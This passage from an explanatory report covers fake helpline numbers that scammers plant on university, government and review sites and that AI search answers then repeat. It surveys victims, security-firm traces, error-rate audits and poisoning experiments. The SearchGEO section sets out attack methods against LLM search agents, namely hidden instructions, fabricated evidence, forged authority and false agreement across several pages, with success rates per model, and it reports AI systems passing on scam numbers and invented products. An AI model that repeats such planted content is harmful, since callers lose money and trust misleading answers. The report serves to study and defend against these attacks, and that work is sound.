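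Knutsson's report appeared three days before the release, so the American Express caller almost certainly used the old Siri. The person in Canada could have used either version, depending on the phone, its software and the date of the call. The new Siri may repeat planted numbers, but neither case shows that it does, and nobody has yet documented it doing so.

### What the callers had in common

Most of these people called because they couldn't get help any other way. Rivlin had tried the app, and Gaudreau wanted to talk to a person at a company that doesn't take calls. The consumer advocate Christopher Elliott told AARP that customers have become desperate to talk to someone from a company. Travelers also have a deadline. David Calder, a retired aircraft engineer who had visited some 30 countries, spent more than a day clicking on a broken rebooking link from Lufthansa as his trip to Budapest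 approached. He then searched for the airline's number and reached a scammer using the name "Ethan", according to AARP's *Frequent Flier Lands in a $12,000 Scam*.

The impostors seemed to know the business, but much of what they knew was public, such as the price of a cruise shuttle, or came from the callers. Ethan asked Calder for his reservation code, and the woman on the Facebook line asked Gaudreau for his account details. The Delta impostor may have guessed at the mismatched name, since such a problem is believable to anyone who has changed their name.

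Calder's call was also among the most expensive. He agreed to pay $12,137 for first-class seats, which Ethan promised Lufthansa would refund. His bank reversed some other charges but refused to reverse this one because he had authorized it. When he finally reached the real airline, it moved him to a flight about an hour later for free. The largest completed loss was $100,000. Fortune reported, and Ovide retold, that a man lost this amount after calling a false support line for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that he had found in a Google listing. Neither account mentions an AI answer. Victims recovered most or all of their money in the cases that clearly involve an AI answer, but those cases are too few to suggest that AI answers lead to smaller losses.

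### Why these reports can't be counted

Every case here became public because someone noticed the fraud and told a journalist, an advocate, a complaints website or their followers. People who never noticed, or were too embarrassed to say anything, are missing. Journalists also prefer a striking story, such as an 82-year-old's retirement savings, to an $80 activation fee. Elliott said he gets a case every week from someone who googled an airline's number and reached a scammer. That suggests a steady problem, but like Couch-Friedman, he hears mostly from people who look for an advocate. Google could probably make a better estimate, but according to Ovide, it doesn't say how often bogus listings trick people.

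The number of articles is even less useful than the number of victims. The BBB's 2019 warning spread through national news, technology sites and community newsletters, but most of the coverage features the same two people. Rivlin's one phone call led to a Facebook video, a newspaper column, an entry in an incident database and several technology articles. A reader who searched for this scam in late 2025 could easily have thought that many cruise passengers had fallen for it.

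## Where the planted numbers came from

Victims can usually say which number they called, but rarely which web page it came from. Three companies that sell protection against online threats, ZeroFox, Aurascape and Graphika, have tried to trace false numbers back to the pages where they appeared.

### Dozens of files in one day

ZeroFox's analysts searched for a way to contact a travel company, which they do not name. One of the first results in Bing was a PDF with false contact details on a University of Michigan shared drive. They found dozens of similar PDFs on the drive from the previous 24 hours, aimed at customers of companies in several industries. They published their findings in *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* on July 24, 2025.

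The analysts found more false numbers on other trusted sites, including those of Pennsylvania's Gaming Control Board and an intelligence studies program at the University of Texas. The scammers had also copied the material to Goodreads, where people discuss books, and posted long lists of the files' addresses on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. ZeroFox thinks they did this to get the files indexed, which is plausible because crawlers follow links.

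ZeroFox found one phone number in a PDF on the University of Texas site, and then in a Google AI answer that presented it as genuine. Two ten-digit numbers are very unlikely to match by chance, so Google's answer almost certainly drew on the scammers' material. But the scammers had spread their numbers over many pages, and the match doesn't show which of those pages Google used. ZeroFox says it got the same result with other numbers, websites and brands, but it doesn't say how many it tried or how often it failed.

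The company's marketing made stronger claims than its analysts did. In *SEO Poisoning*, Bullock added ChatGPT to the headline and wrote that scammers are effectively "training" language models to repeat false information. The analysts' report has no ChatGPT example. Nothing in it suggests that anyone changed a model, and retrieval is enough to explain the Texas case.

### Right answers from bad sources

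Aurascape, which sells software for controlling how companies' employees use AI, reported on December 8, 2025, that its researchers had asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the official Emirates reservations number and got a scam call center's. When they asked about booking a British Airways flight, Perplexity gave the same number and described it as "commonly used". Anyone who saw the same number given for two competing airlines would suspect a mistake, but a customer normally asks about only one.

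Google's AI Overview gave several false numbers for Emirates, along with step-by-step booking instructions. It cited ten sources, including what looked like government and university websites, according to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*. If the same scammers wrote all ten pages, they support the numbers no better than one page would, even though a list that long is reassuring.

Aurascape calls the technique "LLM phone-number poisoning" (an LLM is a large language model), though Gizmodo points out that scammers have not damaged the model itself. Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher, also ruled out hallucination.

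Aurascape's most original finding is that, in multiple tests, AI systems gave an airline's real contact details while also drawing on pages that contained scam numbers. Someone who checked only the phone number would have missed the planted pages among the sources. Deng said it was only a matter of time before more of those pages affected the answers. That may be right, but the tests also show that a system can retrieve a bad page and still choose the right number. Only repeated tests that record both the sources and the answers could show whether planted pages are affecting more answers over time.

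Gizmodo couldn't reproduce the problem in a quick test. Perplexity refused to give a phone number for Emirates, even when pressed, and recommended the airline's website. Gizmodo took this as a sign that AI companies were starting to notice the problem. But Emirates was Aurascape's main example, so a better answer about Emirates is weak evidence that answers about other airlines have improved.

Perplexity also warned that many of the "Emirates" numbers online belong to third-party agencies, so some of the people who answer planted numbers might sell real tickets at inflated prices, while others steal card details. Aurascape says that none of the numbers belongs to the airlines, which is easy to check. It also says that they lead to scam call centers, but its announcement doesn't describe any calls.

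Aurascape's belief that it had found the first real-world campaign of this kind is doubtful, even though it limited the claim to airline numbers. ZeroFox had described the same pattern five months earlier, with a travel company as its first example. On October 10, 2025, Woodard (2025), an analyst at the security company CYJAX, described in *Engine Fault* at least 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, all with the same phone number. Woodard's only evidence that an AI answer had repeated the number was a Reddit user's report that Google's AI gave it for United Airlines. The user called it and hung up because a person answered at once. Aurascape documented the AI answers much better.

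One of Woodard's 14 airlines was Swiss. Scammers were therefore publishing false Swiss helplines a year before Couch-Friedman found some in AI Mode.

### A number in use since 2016

Graphika, which investigates deceptive activity online, looked at scams against users of the payment services Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Its report, *Dial F for Fraud*, is undated but was online by March 2026. The researchers found PDFs with false support numbers on 14 "likely compromised" websites, including local government and university sites.

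Some of the files targeted people who wanted to add money to Apple Pay without a debit card, and others targeted people trying to report fraud. Someone reporting fraud may have just lost money and expects to answer questions about their account, so a scammer's request for account details seems normal.

An AI Overview that Graphika analyzed combined legitimate advice about Apple Pay with a scammer's number, which it presented as a main contact. A user who recognized the advice as correct would have had more reason to trust the number. Graphika's summary mentions several such "instances", but its article describes only this one.

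Graphika traced the same number back to nearly identical scams in November 2016, years before Google introduced AI Overviews. The scammers may not have had to change much for AI search, since the kind of page they had been writing for ordinary results also worked there. The number remained useful to scammers for more than nine years, though Graphika doesn't say whether the line worked throughout that time or whether anyone tried to have it disconnected.

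The researchers also noticed that several of the compromised sites displayed the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, although it did not match the sites' own domains. They took this as a sign of a coordinated operation, but separate groups could also have used the same tools.

### Borrowed reputation, ready answers and repetition

All three companies found false numbers on government and university websites and believe scammers chose those sites for their reputation. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) relays the view that the numbers probably appear on low-profile sites. Both accounts can be true, because scammers publish the same number in many places.

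Woodard's 154 pages were on a free hosting service run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, so they did not depend on a university's reputation. But the DFIR Report's *BengalSEO Part 1*, an investigation of a technical-support scam, found that pages on free platforms, including Cloudflare's and Google Sites, appeared most often at the top of search results. The investigators thought search engines probably trusted the platforms.

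ZeroFox says that Gemini and Copilot, Google's and Microsoft's AI assistants, score sources by domain and generally rate .gov and .edu addresses as more trustworthy. It presents this as fact but cites no document or statement from either company, so the claim is better treated as an inference from the answers the analysts saw. The files also ranked well in ordinary search, so an AI system could have used them just because they were among the first results it retrieved. One way to test the claim would be to put identical text on a university's site and on an obscure one and compare the answers. None of the three companies reports such a test.

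Many of the pages also pose a question that a customer might type, such as how to reach a live agent, and immediately answer it with a phone number. Aurascape says that this format is easy for language models to parse and quote. Woodard describes an older campaign that used the format in ordinary search. Scammers targeting users of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase marked up a page as a list of frequently asked questions so that Google might display their false answer directly in the results.

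Honest companies write questions and answers too, so the format alone is no sign of fraud, but constant repetition of a phone number is more suspicious. One of Woodard's pages, supposedly about Singapore Airlines, listed the same number nine times in plain text with no design, which a real airline has little reason to do.

The scammers also repeat a number across unrelated sites. If a university PDF, a book forum and a review all give the same number, they look like independent sources that agree. ZeroFox lists this false agreement among the reasons the models accepted the numbers, but its analysts could not isolate its effect because the same numbers also appeared on reputable sites and in question-and-answer form. Experiments would be needed to measure how much false agreement alone sways a language model.

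People can use this repetition as a warning. If a search for the number shows it listed for several competing airlines, there is good reason not to call it. A number listed under only one company's name may still be fake, since scammers can use a different number for each company.

### A planted file does not prove a break-in

Strangers can often put a PDF on a university's website without hacking it. Many sites have forms that let visitors attach a file, such as a résumé, and some store the attachments in a public folder. An uploaded PDF then gets an address on the university's domain, where a search engine can find it.

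*Threat Actors Use File Upload Bugs to Distribute Fake Support Numbers* (Jawa, 2025) describes scammers who used such forms to publish false airline helplines. Jawa's team at Doppel, another company that sells protection against impersonation, uploaded a harmless, clearly labeled test file to one of the affected sites, and the file was publicly accessible immediately. The forms belonged to websites that run on Drupal, a free program for managing web pages. Drupal's security team had warned in 2016 about letting anonymous visitors upload files to public folders, according to The Drop Times' *Search-Spam Campaigns Exploit Public Uploads on Trusted Domains*.

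Website owners have confirmed this explanation for other spam campaigns. UNESCO told SecurityWeek that an outsider had abused its web forms. A Georgia Tech spokesperson blamed how sites and their forms are configured, and said that most commercial security scanners cannot easily detect the problem. After a similar wave of PDFs in 2023, the researcher John Scott-Railton compared them to opportunistic infections, according to TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites*. In his view, they show up on sites with misconfigured services, unpatched software and other security problems.

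ZeroFox does not explain how the files got onto the Michigan drive. They could have come through a stolen account, a folder that anyone could write to, or some other weakness. ZeroFox recommends that universities add logins or anti-bot checks to their upload pages, which suggests it suspected open uploads. Graphika's phrase "likely compromised" doesn't specify the method either, and it is also unclear how the files that Couch-Friedman found at Rutgers got there.

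Aurascape found airline names and false numbers in Yelp reviews and YouTube video descriptions. Scammers didn't need to exploit a weakness in either site, because both let anyone with an account post. Yelp can't close this opening the way a university can fix a badly configured form, because its business depends on reviews from the public. It has to find the false reviews among the genuine ones.

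### How many sites, and for how long

None of the three companies measured how long the planted files stayed online. The best figures come from research on a related kind of spam, PDFs that tempt readers to click a harmful link. For *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues checked millions of web addresses every day for 13 months in 2022 and 2023. More than 2.7 million of them served such a file at least once. An average file stayed online for about five months, and the scammers kept adding new ones to the same sites.

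The researchers also tested whether notifying the affected sites helps. They divided the sites into two groups and emailed the contacts for one group three times in a month. About 30% of the files in that group disappeared, compared with 6% in the other. But 97% of the notified sites later served files that the researchers had not seen before. Most of the people responsible had apparently deleted some files without fixing the problem that allowed them to be put there. One recipient answered all three emails, insisted that the files were harmless and refused to remove them.

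A PDF with a false phone number might last even longer because it needs no harmful link for security software to detect. Even with the link-based files, Google Safe Browsing, which many browsers use to warn people about dangerous pages, had blocked only 0.4% of the addresses. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for files with phone numbers.

UpGuard's *Adult Supervision* gives an idea of how many trusted sites are open to this kind of abuse. The security company searched the copyright complaints that adult performers and studios had sent to Google since 2011. By May 2026, the complaints named 1,799 government and education domains in 77 countries. UpGuard inferred from the complaints that these domains were likely compromised, but it did not examine each site. It also warns that the recent growth partly reflects better detection. The pages advertised adult content, not helplines,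 but a site that lets strangers post spam for one could easily end up with spam for the other.

### What the companies did not count

ZeroFox, Aurascape and Graphika all have a commercial reason to describe a growing threat. Graphika's article and Bullock's version of the ZeroFox findings both end with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Bullock calls the problem "a trust crisis unfolding in real time", while ZeroFox's own analysts had rated it "low" in criticality. But Couch-Friedman, who was helping travelers and not selling security software, later found the same kind of files on the same kinds of sites, so the companies' basic finding does not depend on trusting them.

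The three companies' examples don't show how often AI systems give out planted numbers, because none of the companies reports how many questions it asked in total or how many answers were free of planted numbers. Couch-Friedman's searches don't show this either.

They did not count calls or victims either. A security company can search the web for a phone number, but it normally can't see who dials it. Phone companies can, as NRK's figures from Norway show.

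The three companies also did not identify the people who answered the phones. The DFIR Report did trace the technical-support scam it investigated, with high confidence, to a group in Rajasthan, India, that had been active since at least 2015 and ran a call center. The investigators found the same visitor-tracking code on the scam pages and on the group's ordinary business websites. They also found email addresses linked to one of the group's companies in the public records of the software accounts used to build the pages. The pages offered help with products such as tax software, antivirus programs and streaming services, and the investigators do not connect them to AI answers. Graphika's shared icons and Woodard's single phone number are similar clues, but so far they connect pages only to other pages.

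## How often AI answers give a wrong number

Measuring how often an ordinary caller would get a wrong number requires putting a fixed list of questions to an AI system and checking every answer. Several marketing companies have done this by comparing each answer with a reference, such as the website of the company being asked about, and counting the mismatches. The resulting error rate is less useful to callers than the fraud rate, which is the share of answers whose number leads to a scam call center. No English-language audit seems to have measured the fraud rate.

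### The Seer audit

Seer Interactive, a digital marketing agency, began its audit after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given a scam number for Chase Bank. Seer's chief executive, Wil Reynolds, first asked six AI models for his company's number. Four gave a number, and only one of those was right.

The agency then asked seven AI systems 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The systems were ChatGPT, Meta's assistant, Perplexity, Claude, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Seer's article is undated, but Stan Ventures' *AI Search Gets Phone Numbers Wrong 36% of the Time* (2025) covered it on December 31, 2025, so the answers are at least eleven months old.

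The systems gave a number 91% of the time, and AI Mode 99% of the time. Seer found 64% of these numbers on the brand's customer-service pages, and the headline figure of 36% wrong is the share missing from those pages. It found 93% on the page that the AI system had cited. Only 27% matched the brand's Google Business Profile, the listing that Google displays for a business.

Seer doesn't publish the number of answers behind these percentages. If it ran each of its 178 questions once on each of the seven systems, it got 1,246 answers. About 1,134 of them would have contained a number, and about 408 of those numbers would not have been on the service pages. The real counts must be somewhat different, because Seer reports 338 queries for banking alone, which is more than 178 and not a multiple of seven.

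A number missing from a company's service page may still work. In Seer's example, an AI Overview gave one toll-free number for IHG Hotels, another AI system gave a different one from the complaints site PissedConsumer, and IHG's website lists several, divided by country. Seer acknowledges that all of them may reach IHG. If IHG's service page didn't list the number from the complaints site, the audit would count it as wrong even if it reached the company. A similar problem probably explains the low match with Google's business profiles, which Seer thinks often list a corporate office.

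The audit suggests that the systems invented few of the numbers. If the percentages all cover the same answers, at least 29% of the numbers were on a cited page but not on the brand's service page. The systems probably copied these numbers, about 329 in all, and some may be old, belong to another department, or be planted. Third-party sites made up 59% of the citations, and Seer warns that scammers can get into the ones that publish users' contributions. But Seer doesn't report calling any of the numbers. A scammer's number shouldn't be on a company's own service page, so the results fit any fraud rate from zero to 36%.

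Seer also ranks the systems, with Gemini the most accurate at 89% and ChatGPT the least at 68%. The overall results of the three checks (64%, 27% and 93%) all fall outside that range, but an average must lie between the lowest and highest scores in it. Seer must therefore have used a fourth measure or a different set of answers for the ranking, and it doesn't explain which. This makes the ranking weak evidence that Gemini can be trusted to give a correct phone number.

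The agency sells GEO services and ends its article by offering them, so it benefits when companies worry about the AI answers their customers see. To its credit, it published the IHG example, which weakens its headline.

### Why other audits get such different rates

Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?* describes a larger check, of 10,000 local businesses in the United States. Insites, which sells software for tracking how AI systems describe a business, compared the answers with Google Business Profiles and counted a wrong phone number for 30% of the businesses on ChatGPT and 39% on Perplexity. Seer used the same reference and found that 73% of the numbers didn't match. Seer's rate is likely higher because a national brand's profile may list its headquarters, while a plumber's lists the line that customers call. Insites says its rates are probably somewhat too high, because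 many businesses use extra numbers to track where their calls come from, and these count as errors even though they reach the right business.

The source used to check answers can also make a system look more accurate than it is. In its 2026 index, the marketing company SOCi found business information to be about 68% accurate on ChatGPT and Perplexity but 100% accurate on Gemini, which draws on Google Maps, according to Search Engine Land's *AI local visibility is up to 30x harder than ranking in Google*. If an auditor takes the correct number from Google's listings, a system that reads the same listings will score almost perfectly, even if a scammer has changed the listing, as Mike Blumenthal showed was possible with his laptop-repair test.

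Seer Interactive found a much lower rate in a second audit, in May and June 2026. *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* covers 28,123 answers from six AI systems to questions about Seer itself. Of these answers, 2.8% were inaccurate. AI Overviews had the highest rate of the six, at 5.7%. The 2.8% isn't directly comparable with the 36% from half a year earlier, because the second audit covered one company and asked about such things as its services, leadership and locations. It also counted refusals, which made up 31% of the answers, separately.

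The measured error rate depends just as much on how an auditor treats unconfirmed answers. PPC Land reported on an August 2026 audit in which the research firm Empirank checked 1,257 factual claims that an OpenAI system had made about 182 local businesses. The evidence contradicted 24 of the claims, or 1.9%. Empirank could neither confirm nor rule out another 479, which it kept in a separate category. Counting those as errors would have raised the rate to 40%. Seer's 36% combines wrong and unconfirmed answers, because it includes every number that Seer couldn't find on a service page.

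Empirank's 24 errors were spread over 20 businesses, so 11% of the businesses had at least one. A customer with one question would care more about the share of answers that are wrong, while a company would want to know whether any answer about it is wrong.

### Tracing paid articles into AI answers

The strongest measurement of planted content in live AI answers concerns product recommendations in China. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced a network of paid articles from the accounts that published them to the AI answers that cited them.

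The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a business that sells GEO. They noted which other clients the publishing accounts promoted, searched three Chinese content platforms for those clients' names to find more accounts, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing titles with other accounts, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They analyzed 1,985 accounts, with 466,357 articles that they classified as paid placements.

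The researchers knew for certain only that their own two articles were paid for. They inferred the rest from titles, account histories and a text classifier. A human annotator agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles. In a separate check of 72 accounts, the researchers' rule flagged 60 of the 65 that the annotator considered part of the network, but also five of the seven that the annotator considered ordinary. The network count therefore probably includes some innocent accounts, though seven accounts are too few to show how many.

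In October 2026, the team put nine shopping questions, such as which brand of liver pills is good, to nine AI systems, usually three times each. It could retrieve 1,580 of the distinct pages that the answers cited. Tang and colleagues traced between 4.5% and 20% of these pages to the network. The range comes from three definitions:

- **Strict:** an account in the network wrote the page. This misses copies on other websites.
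- **Extended:** the definition also covers pages whose title closely matches one of the network's articles for the same client, or whose byline names one of its accounts.
- **Broad:** the definition also covers any other page that names the client, including genuine news and reviews.

| System | Cited pages | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine systems | 1,580 | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
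| Wenxin (Baidu) | 338 | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| AI Overviews | 160 | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| AI Mode | 76 | 0% | 5% | 13% |

Most of the strict total comes from Wenxin, an assistant made by the Chinese search company Baidu. Wenxin cited about 61 of the roughly 71 pages, and it often draws on a publishing platform that Baidu runs. The 2% for AI Overviews is only about three pages. The study shows that paid articles of this kind reach Google's answers, but it is too small to give a reliable rate for Google. All nine questions were also about products and services sold to Chinese customers.

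A cited page doesn't always determine the answer. The network's articles called one client, a bicycle brand, the "king" of road bikes. Gemini repeated this, as did Wenxin in two of three attempts. AI Overviews named an established rival instead and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. Across the nine questions, the client appeared in 59% of answers when at least one cited page named it, and in 15% otherwise. The researchers don't claim that the paid articles caused this difference, since some clients also get genuine coverage.

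The team also found 335 accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. It excluded them because they belonged to a different operation, so none of the percentages measures planted phone numbers. The same method could be used to trace false hotlines, and it might even be easier. The broad definition includes many innocent pages because honest reviewers also write about bicycle brands, whereas a scammer's phone number should appear only on the scammer's own pages, sites that copied them, and pages that warn people about it.

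### What a count of fraudulent numbers would need

An auditor would have to start from questions people really ask. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, reported that 47% of responses from seven AI search systems were risky. But they built their queries from 100 websites they already knew to be malicious, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users run into such sites. None of the seven systems was Google's. The researchers also removed pages that hackers had placed on otherwise harmless websites, the kind of page where Couch-Friedman found several of her false numbers.

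Srinivasan and colleagues also took their search phrases from scam sites, but looked up how often people used each one. About a third of the phrases had fewer than 100 searches a month worldwide, and only 1.7% had more than 100,000. An auditor could use such figures to give false answers to common questions more weight.

The auditor would also need to record whether an AI answer appeared. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) found AI Overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries. The share may be higher when people look for a helpline. MarTech's *Time to check your phone numbers in AI Overviews* reports that in a study of 66,000 search terms by the marketing firm Local SEO Guide, "phone number" and "customer service" were among the ten phrases most likely to produce an AI Overview.

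An auditor has to ask each question many times. When Tang and colleagues asked a question three times, the answers were consistent about whether to name the client in only 71% of cases. When the marketing agency Fractl asked AI models for recommendations twice, roughly half of the suggested brands changed, ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026. The search analytics company SISTRIX also found that AI Mode replaced 56% of its citations each week, according to PPC Land. An audit that lasts one afternoon could easily miss a planted page that AI Mode cites the following week. The auditor should also save a copy of every cited page in case its owner deletes it.

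An audit needs a large sample to detect planted numbers if they are rare. If one answer in 1,000 contained a planted number, an auditor would need about 3,000 independent answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With about 1,134 answers, as in the Seer audit, the auditor would have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, the 27,000 monthly searches for "Facebook customer service" in 2017 would have produced 27 false answers a month.

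The auditor also needs a better list of real numbers than a single web page provides. Each company would have to confirm all of its lines, including regional ones, recently retired ones and those it uses to track calls. Companies such as Swiggy would have to confirm that they have no customer line.

Finally, someone has to call the numbers that don't match. Checking them against public lists of reported scams would not be enough, because Srinivasan and colleagues found only 26% of their scam numbers on any of the lists they consulted. A caller can tell an impostor from a dead line, a private person or an independent travel agency that sells real tickets. Miramirkhani and colleagues made such calls for their 2016 study. The Seer audit would have required at most about 408 calls, and likely far fewer, since several systems probably gave the same wrong number.

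## Experiments in manipulating AI answers

Experimenters publish or insert a claim they know is false, then check whether it appears in the AI's answer. This makes an error much easier to trace to its source than in an audit, which counts wrong answers but seldom shows what caused them. Most published experiments used invented products or jokes instead of phone numbers.

### Tests on live services

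In August 2024, Mike Blumenthal tried to change a laptop-repair shop's phone number on its Google listing. He bought a forwarding number and asked three other search specialists to suggest it to Google as the shop's new number. Near Media's *Hacking a Business Phone Number on a Google Listing Is (Still) Easy* reports that Google rejected the first suggestion at once, put the second on hold, and published the third 22 minutes after Blumenthal sent the specialists his request.

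Google emailed one of the listing's managers about the change but not Blumenthal, the primary owner, who found only a small notice on the editing page. He couldn't tell whether the third suggestion succeeded because three people had agreed or because the third volunteer had the longest record of contributions. Google told Ovide that it considers both factors.

The test changed a business listing, not a web page or an AI answer, and it involved one small shop. But scammers had already redirected airlines' phone numbers on Google in 2023, according to Near Media. Gemini draws on Google Maps for business details, so a changed listing might appear in an AI answer, though Blumenthal didn't test that.

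In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested AI answers by writing an article for his personal website, which took him 20 minutes. The article ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs, put him first and cited a championship that never took place. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Ticong (2026) reported in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google clarified its spam policies after the BBC published his findings.

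Germain chose a topic that was easy to manipulate. Almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out, so his article had no competition. His test is therefore a better guide to narrow questions, such as how to reach an airline's after-hours rebooking line, than to questions about the airline's main number.

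Germain described two more attempts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. In one, he made up a list of traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the list during the recording, an AI Overview presented the officers as real. In the other, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later hot dog contest, but the AI system still named Germain.

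Germain guesses that this happened because several pages mentioned his title by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, a page that debunks a claim can make the claim look better supported. The same could happen with a page that prints a scam number to warn people about it.

Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand, Xarumei. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, first asked eight AI systems 56 questions about the brand, some of which assumed events that had never happened. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, while ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 correctly. Gemini and AI Mode often refused to treat the brand as real because it didn't appear in their search results or training data.

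Ahrefs then had false stories about Xarumei published on other sites, and an official FAQ denying them published on the brand's own site. Almost every system used the false stories anyway, according to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*. The researcher, Mateusz Makosiewicz, concluded that the systems use the most detailed story. If he is right, companies such as Swiggy that have no helpline would be at a disadvantage, because they can only say that they don't have one.

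However, the test can't show how AI tools would treat a real company's denial. Roger Montti objected in Search Engine Journal that Xarumei had no standing as a brand, so its website was just another unknown site alongside the three that contradicted it. He also questioned Claude's perfect score in the first round, because Claude had refused or been unable to visit the brand's website.

### False pages among real results

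A live test can show that a false claim appears in an AI system's answer, but the experimenter can't control which other pages the system finds. To solve this problem, Chen, Ren and colleagues built a testing system called SearchGEO (*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, 2026). They gave 13 language models a search tool and asked them 44 questions, divided equally among health, finance, law and consumer technology. One question was about supplements for type 2 diabetes. The models could search several times before answering.

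The search tool returned up to ten real Google results, most of which the researchers had saved in advance. For the attacks, they replaced one or three of these results with pages that promoted an invented product or service, but they put nothing false on the web.

Each model faced each question seven times, once with only genuine results and once under each of six attacks. That makes 308 cases per model, of which 264 were attacks. Another language model judged whether each answer recommended the invented product. A recommendation counted even if it came with a caveat such as "consult a professional". (Other researchers use a looser standard. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), an attack succeeds if the answer uses the altered page as a supporting source.)

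None of the 572 answers based on genuine results alone recommended an invented product, so the inserted pages almost certainly caused the recommendations in the other cases. The table shows the success rate of each attack, with separate columns for Google's three models.

| Attack | What the model found | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
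| Hidden instruction | Text that human readers can't see, telling the AI to promote the product | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden evidence | Text that human readers can't see, describing made-up research | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A search extract that praises the product, from a page that never mentions it | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | One page that claims to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% | 18.2% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
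| False agreement | Three pages of different kinds that each recommend the product | 24.8% | 52.3% | 45.5% | 72.7% |
| Authority with citations | A forged authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 65.9% |
| All attacks | | 13.4% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 31.4% |

The models almost never followed hidden instructions, but they were much more likely to accept false evidence, even when it was hidden in the same places. On Gemini 3 Flash, changing the hidden text from a command to a supposed research finding raised the success rate from 2.3% to 18.2%. Planted phone numbers work in a similar way, since a page that lists a false helpline contains no instruction for the model to reject.

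The choice of model mattered more than the type of attack or the subject of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an invented product in none of 264 tests, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 83 (31.4%). Google's three models had the three highest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result doesn't prove that it is immune, because a model with a true rate of 1% would also make no such recommendations in 264 tests about 7% of the time.

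The safest models resisted manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the inserted pages as possibly coordinated and used the other pages to answer. GPT-5.4-mini, which had a rate of 0.8%, usually searched only once, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Relying on training helps against an unknown brand, but it could lead a model to give an outdated phone number.

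A company's cheaper model can be much weaker than its more expensive one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 12.5%, and GPT-5.4-nano had 6.4%. The researchers warn that people on cheaper plans could have less protection without knowing it.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the false pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and the two judges agreed on every one. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the false pages, which changed the outcome in at most one case.

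### Why agreement misleads a model

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of false agreement, which ZeroFox could not do, but they used only Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one page from the false-agreement set, 55% with two, and 77% with three. Adding copies of the same forged authority made almost no difference.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers repeated only the forged authority and not, for example, the same forum post. The results still suggest that a scammer gains little from publishing one file many times and more from putting a phone number on several kinds of site.

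The false pages' position among the ten results had no significant effect. Search ranking still matters, because a page has to be among the results given to the model.

Agreement between web pages is normally good evidence, which makes it useful to an attacker. Suppose an unfamiliar number has a 25% chance of being genuine, or odds of one to three, and a web page is three times as likely to list a genuine number as a fake one. One page listing the number raises the odds to one to one, or 50%. Three independent pages multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, raising them to nine to one, or 90%.

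If a single scammer wrote all three pages, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is still 50%. A model that treats the pages as independent will be 90% confident when it should be undecided. (The figures are made up, but the same error occurs with any others.)

The model would have to recognize that the pages share an origin, which is easier with exact copies than with reworded ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give exact copies much less weight than separate messages. But *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support for another. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), earlier studies showed that a model can recognize where a piece of evidence came from and still not use that information.

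In the most successful attack in SearchGEO, the review cited the forged authority and the forum post cited both, so a careful reader could have traced everything back to one page. For the ten models not made by Google, this attack worked at least as well as false agreement.

False agreement worked slightly better for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers suggest that an obvious claim to authority prompts a model to check it, while plain agreement contains nothing suspicious to check. But the difference was only three cases out of 44 for one model and one for the other, which is too small to need an explanation.

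### Warning the model

The researchers also tried adding a warning to the instructions of three models, telling them to rank sources by reliability, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat everything from the web as potentially hostile. They based the warning on guidance from OWASP, an organization that publishes security advice for software developers.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
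|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |

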